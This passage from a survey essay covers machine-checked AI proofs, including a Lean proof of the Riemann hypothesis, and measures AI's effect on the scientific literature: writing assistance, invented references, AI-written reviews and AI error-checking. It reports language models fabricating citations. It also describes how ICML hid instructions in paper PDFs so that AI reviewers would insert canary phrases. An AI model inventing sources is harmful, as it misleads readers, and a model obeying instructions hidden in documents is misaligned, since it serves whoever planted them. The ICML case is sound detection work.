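Fame helps explain how quickly people checked the Riemann proof. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, but Fukui doubts that the case can show whether dozens of people would have lent their machines overnight to an unknown author. Many of OpenAI's October papers had still not been through the same tests, although most would need far less computing.

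### The case against mass release

The argument over unread proofs began long before AI systems could write them. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a reply to colleagues who hoped to prove mechanically that computer programs were correct, and so be as sure of them as mathematicians are of theorems. They argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it, and that a long mechanical proof can't earn the same belief because nobody can read it and do these things with it.

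DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution. They argue that AI has made proofs effortless to produce, while mathematicians have no more time to read than before. In their view, OpenAI in effect asked mathematicians to drop their own research and sort through its output without pay when it published 722 papers at once.

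DeMillo and Lipton also object that formal definitions can be wrong. In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that a solid with flat faces has V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and mathematicians needed another century to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to misread problems in the same way and then give correct proofs of the wrong theorems. This objection is serious for the October papers, whose formal statements were new, but much weaker for the Riemann proof, because experts had examined and corrected its formal statement years earlier.

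They also question whether the proof-checking software can be trusted. They fear that a false lemma, from which people could prove anything, would go unnoticed among the millions of unread ones in a shared library. But the kernel has to accept every lemma, including the unread ones. They cite the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture as a sign that Lean's kernel and nanoda shared a fault, but de Moura traced it to two unrelated faults. Readers do still have to trust software, though the kernels that accepted the Riemann proof included con-leche, the one with a consistency proof.

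In a November 2026 paper, DeMillo and Lipton predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The Riemann proof contradicted this prediction the same month.

Their remaining objection is that, even if Lean is right, mathematicians learn only one bit of information from a proof that people can't read, which is that it passed. Mathematicians also want to borrow a proof's methods, and a graduate student can't learn a technique from a maze of tiny steps. The Riemann proof had this problem on the day it came out. De Toffoli and Duede hold that an argument people can't understand and share is not a proof.

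It is less true of the October release, because OpenAI had published papers as well as code. Within days Calegari had written a digest of some of the results, and another paper had built on the zeta function result. Alpöge wrote that an argument OpenAI had published about the zeta function was a simpler relative of the method behind his own proof. If at least one reader found an idea in the AI papers that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, at least one of those papers was useful. But most of them were about less famous problems, and may have had no readers.

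Refereeing the 722 papers would take one person a little over three years of full-time work, at nine hours each, which is about the average that editors reported to Greiffenhagen. The whole profession could easily do that much work, but it would fall on the few specialists who can read each paper, and OpenAI could publish another batch before they finished.

DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one theorem and send someone to explain it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts for talks. The speaker would defend the definitions and answer questions, and the company would risk its reputation as any speaker does. This is a good test of whether anyone understands the result, but a much weaker test of whether the result is right. Katz sat through Wiles's lectures without noticing the gap in the Fermat proof. By Alpöge's own account,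 he was not ready to explain the whole Riemann proof when he released it, but the theorem was correct.

The 1979 argument by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis is much stronger as a claim about what makes a proof useful to other mathematicians than as a claim about what makes it trustworthy. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reads it as saying that a proof becomes trustworthy only through its readers, so an unreadable proof can't be trustworthy however well the checker works. If trusting a proof includes trusting that its theorem is true, the Riemann proof is a strong counterexample, since people had excellent reasons to believe the theorem within days. Fukui thinks DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social, but wrong about where the social process would take place. In this case it took place partly before the proof, when people argued over Mathlib's definition,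 and partly afterwards, when others reran the checks in public.

### Welcoming the results, and digesting them

Many mathematicians were upset before the October release. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had come out in September. Two days later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI company Axiom, told students in a Berkeley lecture hall that the profession they were entering might not exist. The angry audience kept interrupting him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

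András Juhász of Oxford is among those who welcome the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he replies to colleagues who want to keep AI away from certain problems so that people can enjoy solving them. He compares them to cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure found by AI because they value the experience of running experiments. He argues that excluding AI does harm if the problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, it is unclear why the public should pay for the research. He adds that readable proofs give people new techniques to study and generalise.

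The comparison with cancer is limited because a drug helps patients even if nobody knows how it works, while a theorem in pure mathematics mostly helps other mathematicians, who often need the method more than the answer. Juhász allows for this by talking about readable, checkable proofs, so his argument applies more directly to the October papers than to the Riemann proof in its first form. DeMillo and Lipton could accept much of his argument if they thought the October papers were readable.

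Calegari was also enthusiastic and called the Riemann proof a new dawn for mathematics. He tells his students that the goal is understanding, not a race to prove something first by pressing a button. He agrees with Jacob Tsimerman that people who prove theorems for personal glory are in the wrong place or the wrong time, but thinks those who want to understand have much to look forward to.

Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from 20 November by how far people had digested them, as Torres explains. This is more useful than sorting them by whether they were welcome. The most digested was a readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. Next was a readable but incomplete account of the same phenomenon in the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

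Tao's ordering also shows what a reader can safely take from each result. A mathematician can use the final theorem of an undigested proof but little else. A partly digested proof also offers an outline and perhaps some lemmas whose purpose people understand. Once specialists have fully digested a proof, others can adapt its methods and ask the specialists whether it still works under weaker assumptions.

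Tao worries that proofs nobody has digested can do harm. According to DeMillo and Lipton, he fears that machine solutions contaminate a problem, because once people know the answer they lose interest in finding a more illuminating proof. DeMillo and Lipton reply that mathematicians have always valued second proofs. Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős, for example, won great admiration for a new proof of the prime number theorem half a century after the first.

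The first weeks after the Riemann proof were fairly encouraging. Sernau and his colleagues shortened it within five days, and people started writing guides to it without waiting to be rewarded. But shortening a proof is only part of digesting it. Reading 76,000 lines at one line a minute would take about eight months full-time, and the reader might still not see why the argument works. Most of the October papers are about much less famous problems, so Tao's worry may be better founded for them.

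### Rules and tools

Mathematicians had started to write rules before the autumn. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, published in June 2026, lists accuracy and reliability among its main concerns. Journal editors were already complaining about a flood of plausible AI papers whose errors were hard to find. Collas (2026) notes that its drafters finished the declaration in under a year, which is fast for a profession slow to adopt new ways of working. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton also hosts an advisory group, but neither the group nor the declaration can stop a company from publishing whatever it likes.

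OpenAI had already been criticized over ten results it released in August. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians thought the company's approach fell short of academic standards. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes how human reviewers responded by assessing the ten proofs on a common form and publishing their reports. This is more open than ordinary refereeing because readers can see what each reviewer looked at, but it would be difficult to repeat for 722 papers.

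OpenAI has reportedly begun having expert referees read selected October papers. DeMillo and Lipton object that the company picks the referees, who know where the papers come from and what outcome the company hopes for. That is a good reason to give less weight to a favourable report, but an error found by one of these referees is as useful as an error found by anyone else.

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, set up a website called ProofForum for AI proofs that nobody has checked. He compares it to GitHub, where programmers share code and correct one another's work (Trombetti 2026, *ProofForum*). Anyone can post a proof, and others can point out gaps, repair them, note that the result is already known, or certify that the argument seems correct. Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open questions in group theory,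 without checking every detail himself. The site could also save computing by letting researchers see what others have already asked an AI system to try.

Trombetti hopes that results will gradually acquire "collective mathematical confidence". That confidence will be more reliable if readers check the results independently. A record of which pages each person had read, and whether they had seen earlier verdicts, would help others judge how independent the checks were. Volunteers have kept a similar record for the Riemann proof, on a public page that lists who has checked what.

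ProofForum also tries to give credit for checking. The economic models in an earlier section predict that too few people will check proofs without a reward. Trombetti wants separate credit for the people who generate a proof, verify it, and turn fifty obscure pages into five clear ones. He calls this last job humanization and thinks it could become one of the central activities of mathematics. That will depend partly on whether hiring committees value a good explanation of someone else's theorem.

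Formal proofs have their own registry, called Palomar. Fukui suggests going further for famous problems by having experts agree on the formal statements in advance and letting anyone submit a proof for a computer to check. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures is an early version of this, and it already includes the magic-square problem that Fukui could not solve. The arrangement would suit only problems that experts can state with existing definitions, which leaves out most ordinary papers.

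The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui thinks these rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly. The two-year wait could still give mathematicians time to understand the proof and agree on who deserves the credit, since Alpöge's note credits Claude with the decisive suggestion.

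## Measurements of the scientific literature since AI writing became common

In fields without a proof checker, readers depend on peer review, reputations and the look of a paper. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, researchers have tried to measure how AI writing affects these safeguards. They have estimated how many papers and reviews AI helped to write, counted references to papers that don't exist, and used AI systems to look for errors in published work.

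### How much of the text AI helped to write

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that AI helped write or edit 89% of biomedical papers published in December 2025. For astronomy, Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, put the share at 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Older estimates were much lower, such as one cited in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), which found AI help in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. That figure is lower partly because AI use has grown since then and partly because the method measured only a minimum. Holzwarth and colleagues' newer method gives 31% for abstracts from the same year.

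These estimates rely on words that language models overuse. One is "these", which appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the trend before ChatGPT. On that trend, 67 of every 100 abstracts would have lacked the word, and AI evidently added it to 17 of them. AI may also have edited abstracts without adding the word, so 17 out of 67, or about a quarter, is the minimum share it touched. Holzwarth and colleagues repeated the calculation with large groups of such words. Nearly every AI-assisted text contains at least one word from a large enough group, so the minimum calculated this way is close to the true share.

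This method depends on predicting how people would have written without AI. Saad and Ting tested it on astronomy papers using words that AI should not make more common, such as "galaxy" and "redshift". The estimated share of papers written with AI help should have been zero, but it was 51%. The papers had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

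The 89% figure for whole biomedical papers may therefore be too high. But Holzwarth and colleagues also analysed random passages of 255 words, where length can't have this effect. In December 2025 they found signs of AI in 68% of passages from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections. If AI helped with the discussion in two-thirds of papers, it helped with at least two-thirds of papers overall. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents also reported using AI to help them write.

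Saad and Ting counted how often marker words appear per thousand words in astronomy papers, and used 392 papers whose authors had disclosed AI use to estimate the rate in assisted papers. For example, if assisted papers used the words three times as often as unassisted ones, and astronomy papers as a whole used them twice as often as before, half the papers would be assisted. The 54% estimate has a statistical error of about eight percentage points either way, but the assumptions affect it more. It rises to about 80% if astronomers' own use of these words stopped growing in 2020, and the lowest estimate under any assumption they tried was 36%.

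Marker words are also becoming less useful for detecting AI use. AI-assisted astronomy papers used them 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026, partly because authors learned to avoid words like "delve". The 87% figure for early 2026 therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the few authors who disclose AI use write like the many who use it without disclosing it.

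A paper counts as AI-assisted in these figures even if its author only used a chatbot to fix the grammar in one section, so the figures don't show how many papers AI wrote. Almost all the disclosures Saad and Ting read mention language editing. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found AI help in 72% of papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% from countries where most are. Much of the AI use is probably translation and correction, which doesn't make the results less reliable.

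### Good writing as a sign of quality

A clear, well-organised paper used to be a quick sign that its author understood the subject and had taken care. Terence Tao has complained that AI has made this sign unreliable in mathematics, and his complaint applies at least as much to fields where nobody can check a result just by reading the paper.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested writing complexity as a signal of quality in 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They used the wording of each abstract to judge whether AI had helped. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

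Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the AI conference ICLR in 2024 showed the same pattern.

If AI had only made polished writing easy to produce, complex writing would no longer be related to quality. Instead the relationship reversed, perhaps because the researchers who left most of the writing to AI had the least to report. But publication is a rough measure of quality, and long sentences are not necessarily good prose. The result also doesn't show that editors and reviewers were fooled, since they judged these papers less favorably. The loss of this signal mainly affects people who read preprints before review.

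After they started using AI, authors also posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who showed no sign of using it. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole increase. They counted each author as using AI from their first paper with signs of it, and someone having a productive year has more chances to be detected.

AI users' reading also seems to have broadened. They were about 12% more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were slightly newer.

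Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may pay more attention to an author's name and university. The experiments with Gowers's and Littlewood's names make this plausible, because a famous name was most persuasive when the argument left readers in doubt. That would be bad for the researchers who gain most from AI help. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% more papers on arXiv and 89% more on bioRxiv after adopting AI, and many had been at a disadvantage because they were writing in a second language.

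### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. Unlike most errors, these can be found without expertise, by checking whether the cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They counted only the increase since AI writing began, because typing errors and obscure sources had always made some references impossible to find. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They estimate that these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

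Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references. Their authors tended to have published little before, and small teams invented more references than large ones. Reviewers rarely caught these references. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references were still in the published version.

A separate audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, also found a steep rise in fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

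But the two audits give very different rates of invented references. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* gives the *Lancet* total as 4,046 out of 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central is more than 60 times higher, and the difference in dates explains only part of the gap. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier and did not estimate how many invented ones it missed. Zhao and colleagues' figure could be too high if anything else has made genuine references harder to match since 2022. The true rate is probably between the two.

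An audit can also be completely wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader asked how that number fitted with the rest of the paper, İlter rechecked it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that the software had read the references from PDF files, losing spaces and picking up stray characters, so valid identifiers looked invented. None of the 939 citations it had called phantoms was fabricated. When İlter read the papers' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated, 11 of them in two papers.

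Nine of the 13 references combined parts of real papers with invented authors and altered titles. Two included the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so a program that only checked whether the number existed would have approved them.

Invented references have also appeared in accepted conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found them in about 300 of 17,842 papers (1.7%) from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on teaching computing, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

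An invented reference seldom makes a paper's main result wrong, but it shows that the authors didn't read what they cited and that no reviewer looked it up, which is a reason to doubt the rest of the paper. It can also mislead other authors. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them, so an author who looks up an invented reference there may conclude that it is real.

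Citations of real papers for claims they don't contain are harder to detect, and neither audit counted them. The First Proof referees found AI answers that relied on theorems missing from the papers they cited. To find such an error, a reader has to read the cited paper, which the citation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Reviews written by AI

Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, used it to examine the public reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that AI had written 15,899 reviews in full and that more than half showed some AI involvement. As a control, the company ran the software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT was available, and it classed none of them as fully AI-written.

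That control shows that the detector seldom mistakes unaided human writing for AI writing, but not whether it can distinguish a review that AI wrote from one that a person wrote and AI heavily edited. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with another on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-written and the other classed 5%, mainly because they treated edited reviews differently. But both found AI involvement in more than half the reviews.

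*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) offers some evidence that Pangram's AI detector is accurate. It found 58 cases in which authors had publicly accused a reviewer of using AI, and Pangram had classed 50 of those reviews as fully AI-written. But authors probably complained about the most obvious cases, which are also the easiest for software to detect.

ICML, another large AI conference, obtained firmer evidence in 2026. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use AI at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that an AI system would see but a human reader would not. The instructions told the AI system to include in its review two particular phrases, which the organisers had chosen at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of picking any given pair was less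 than one in ten billion, so a review containing both was almost certainly the work of an AI system.

The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. This is a minimum, because the trick caught only reviewers who gave the PDF to an AI system and copied its answer, and because it was publicly known for most of the review period.

AI reviews also make length a weaker sign that somebody read the paper carefully. Emi found that AI-written reviews were longer than human ones and gave higher scores. Emi points out that many authors will already have asked a language model for criticism before submitting. A reviewer who does the same may repeat those objections and miss the same errors. In the randomized ICLR trial, by contrast, people were responsible for the reviews and AI only commented on them.

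### Looking for errors with AI

AI can also check papers that people have already reviewed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for clear-cut mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers.

Bianchi and colleagues checked by hand 316 of the mistakes GPT-5 reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in some of their own papers, and GPT-5 found 60% of them. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, so if those rates held throughout, the average paper would contain about 4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60, or 6.5 mistakes. But the planted mistakes may have been easier or harder to find than real ones. Most of the mistakes were minor, though GPT-5 flagged between a quarter and a third of the papers,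 depending on the venue, as containing one that might affect how readers interpret the results.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. If each of the eleven systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently at its own rate, the chance that all of them would miss a given error would be less than one in 6,000. They all missed seven, so some errors were hard for every system.

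All seven were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure the researchers had taken. Without that statement, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had measured ten things and published only the one that worked, but no system raised that possibility. A missing step in a proof is easier to notice because the next line doesn't follow, whereas a psychology paper may show no sign that a measurement is missing.

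The systems did best when Litvak pooled everything they found. This is compatible with the Colombian law test, in which a majority vote among 15 models did worse than the best model alone. A majority vote discards an error that only one system found, but pooling keeps it. Pooling also keeps every false alarm, and Litvak didn't measure those.

Newer systems catch far more errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on errors in papers that evaluate public policies. The best models caught about 30% early in 2025 and about five in six by February 2026, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 also reached 99% on methodological errors in clinical studies, and language models did better than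 people. These results are excellent, but they cover only the kinds of error the testers thought to include. It is harder to know how well the systems find errors nobody has thought of.

False alarms can be worse than missed errors, because an expert has to examine each one. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers assessed real papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and a panel judged their objections. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false, but for some the figure was as high as 22.7%. As with referees, the share of objections that are right also depends on how many papers contain errors.

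In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, showed some of the claims to Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist. One supposed error was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but the paper had evidence for it. Torrey looked at only a few papers Torrey already knew, so we can't calculate an error rate, but experts quickly spotted such problems with the list. Anyone who accepted it would have been less critical of the audit than of the papers it criticised.

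A smaller audit in mathematics was more successful. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and all were real, including one in a paper Castillo-Ramirez had co-written. The difference is partly that a specialist can settle whether a proof has a mistake by working through it, while deciding whether a simulation matches observations well enough takes some judgement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an AI agent and human checkers agreed on 86% of the 340 statistical claims they both audited, and that a third check found errors by both.

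### Rules and what they have changed

ICLR requires authors and reviewers to disclose AI use and holds them responsible for what the AI system produces. Such rules are hard to enforce. Saad and Ting found that only 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 disclosed AI use, about one disclosure for every 66 papers that showed signs of it. They think most authors who don't disclose their AI use are avoiding a stigma, since language editing is usually allowed. Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that this concern is justified, because people consistently lost trust in those who admitted using AI. In a March 2026 *PNAS* study cited by Zhao and colleagues, He and Bu concluded that journals' policies had failed to slow the growth of AI-assisted writing.

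Rules against invented references are easier to enforce because the evidence is clear. ICLR used software to look up the references in submissions to its 2026 conference. It often raised false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each suspect paper. The organisers rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, and authors could appeal. ICML instead punished reviewers, rejecting 497 papers belonging to those who had broken their promise not to use AI.

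ArXiv has moderators but no referees, and it has begun to penalise authors for AI-related errors, according to The Decoder. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that its moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. So the moderators were catching many of the worst papers, even though moderation isn't designed to check references. But 79% of invented references still got through. The moderators have little time for each paper, because arXiv received 284,486 submissions in 2025, according to *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (2026).

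According to Litvak, the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have arranged to use Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewing tool, on journal submissions. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink caught 57 of the 100 errors at about $50 a paper, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 at 30 cents a paper. However, Refine.ink also found errors the others missed.

It is too early to say whether any of this has restored readers' confidence, or how much they had lost. The surveys that Holzwarth and colleagues collected asked researchers whether they use AI to write, which doesn't show whether they trust other people's papers less than before.

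### What the counts can't separate

Authors are using more AI and submitting more papers, while better tools are finding more problems. Any one of these changes would raise the number of known bad papers. ICLR received 11,603 submissions for its 2025 conference and 19,525 for 2026, so it would have had about 68% more bad papers even if the average quality had stayed the same.

A rising count of retractions can be misleading. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that retractions grew by about 22% a year between 2000 and 2022, while publications grew by about 6%. At those rates, the share of papers retracted doubles every five years. Nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT, so AI writing can't explain it. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, but many were several years old. Some of the increase must also come from people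 looking harder for fraud.

Detection tools can flag large numbers of papers even if none are retracted. Lacsina's *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* describes a program that searches for signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fake or formulaic papers. These signs don't prove that a paper came from a mill, and the number flagged depends on how strict the program is.

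Bianchi and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by running the same AI checker on papers from every year. The average number of mistakes in papers at NeurIPS, another large AI conference, rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Mistakes still increased when they checked only the first ten pages, so better detection and longer papers can't be the whole explanation. But authors may also have been more rushed, or reviewers more overworked.

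The evidence that AI has harmed the literature is strongest for invented references. They became more frequent after language models came into wide use, and they are more frequent in fields that use more AI and in arXiv papers whose wording suggests AI help. Still, inexperienced authors may be both more likely to use AI and, for unrelated reasons, less likely to check their references.

Counting suspicious papers doesn't show whether published findings have become less reliable. Many findings were unreliable before AI writing became common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that large replication projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. To find out whether AI has made findings less reliable, researchers would have to repeat a random sample of studies from before and after 2022. That would cost far more than running another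 detector, and the newest papers would be several years old by the time the results came in.
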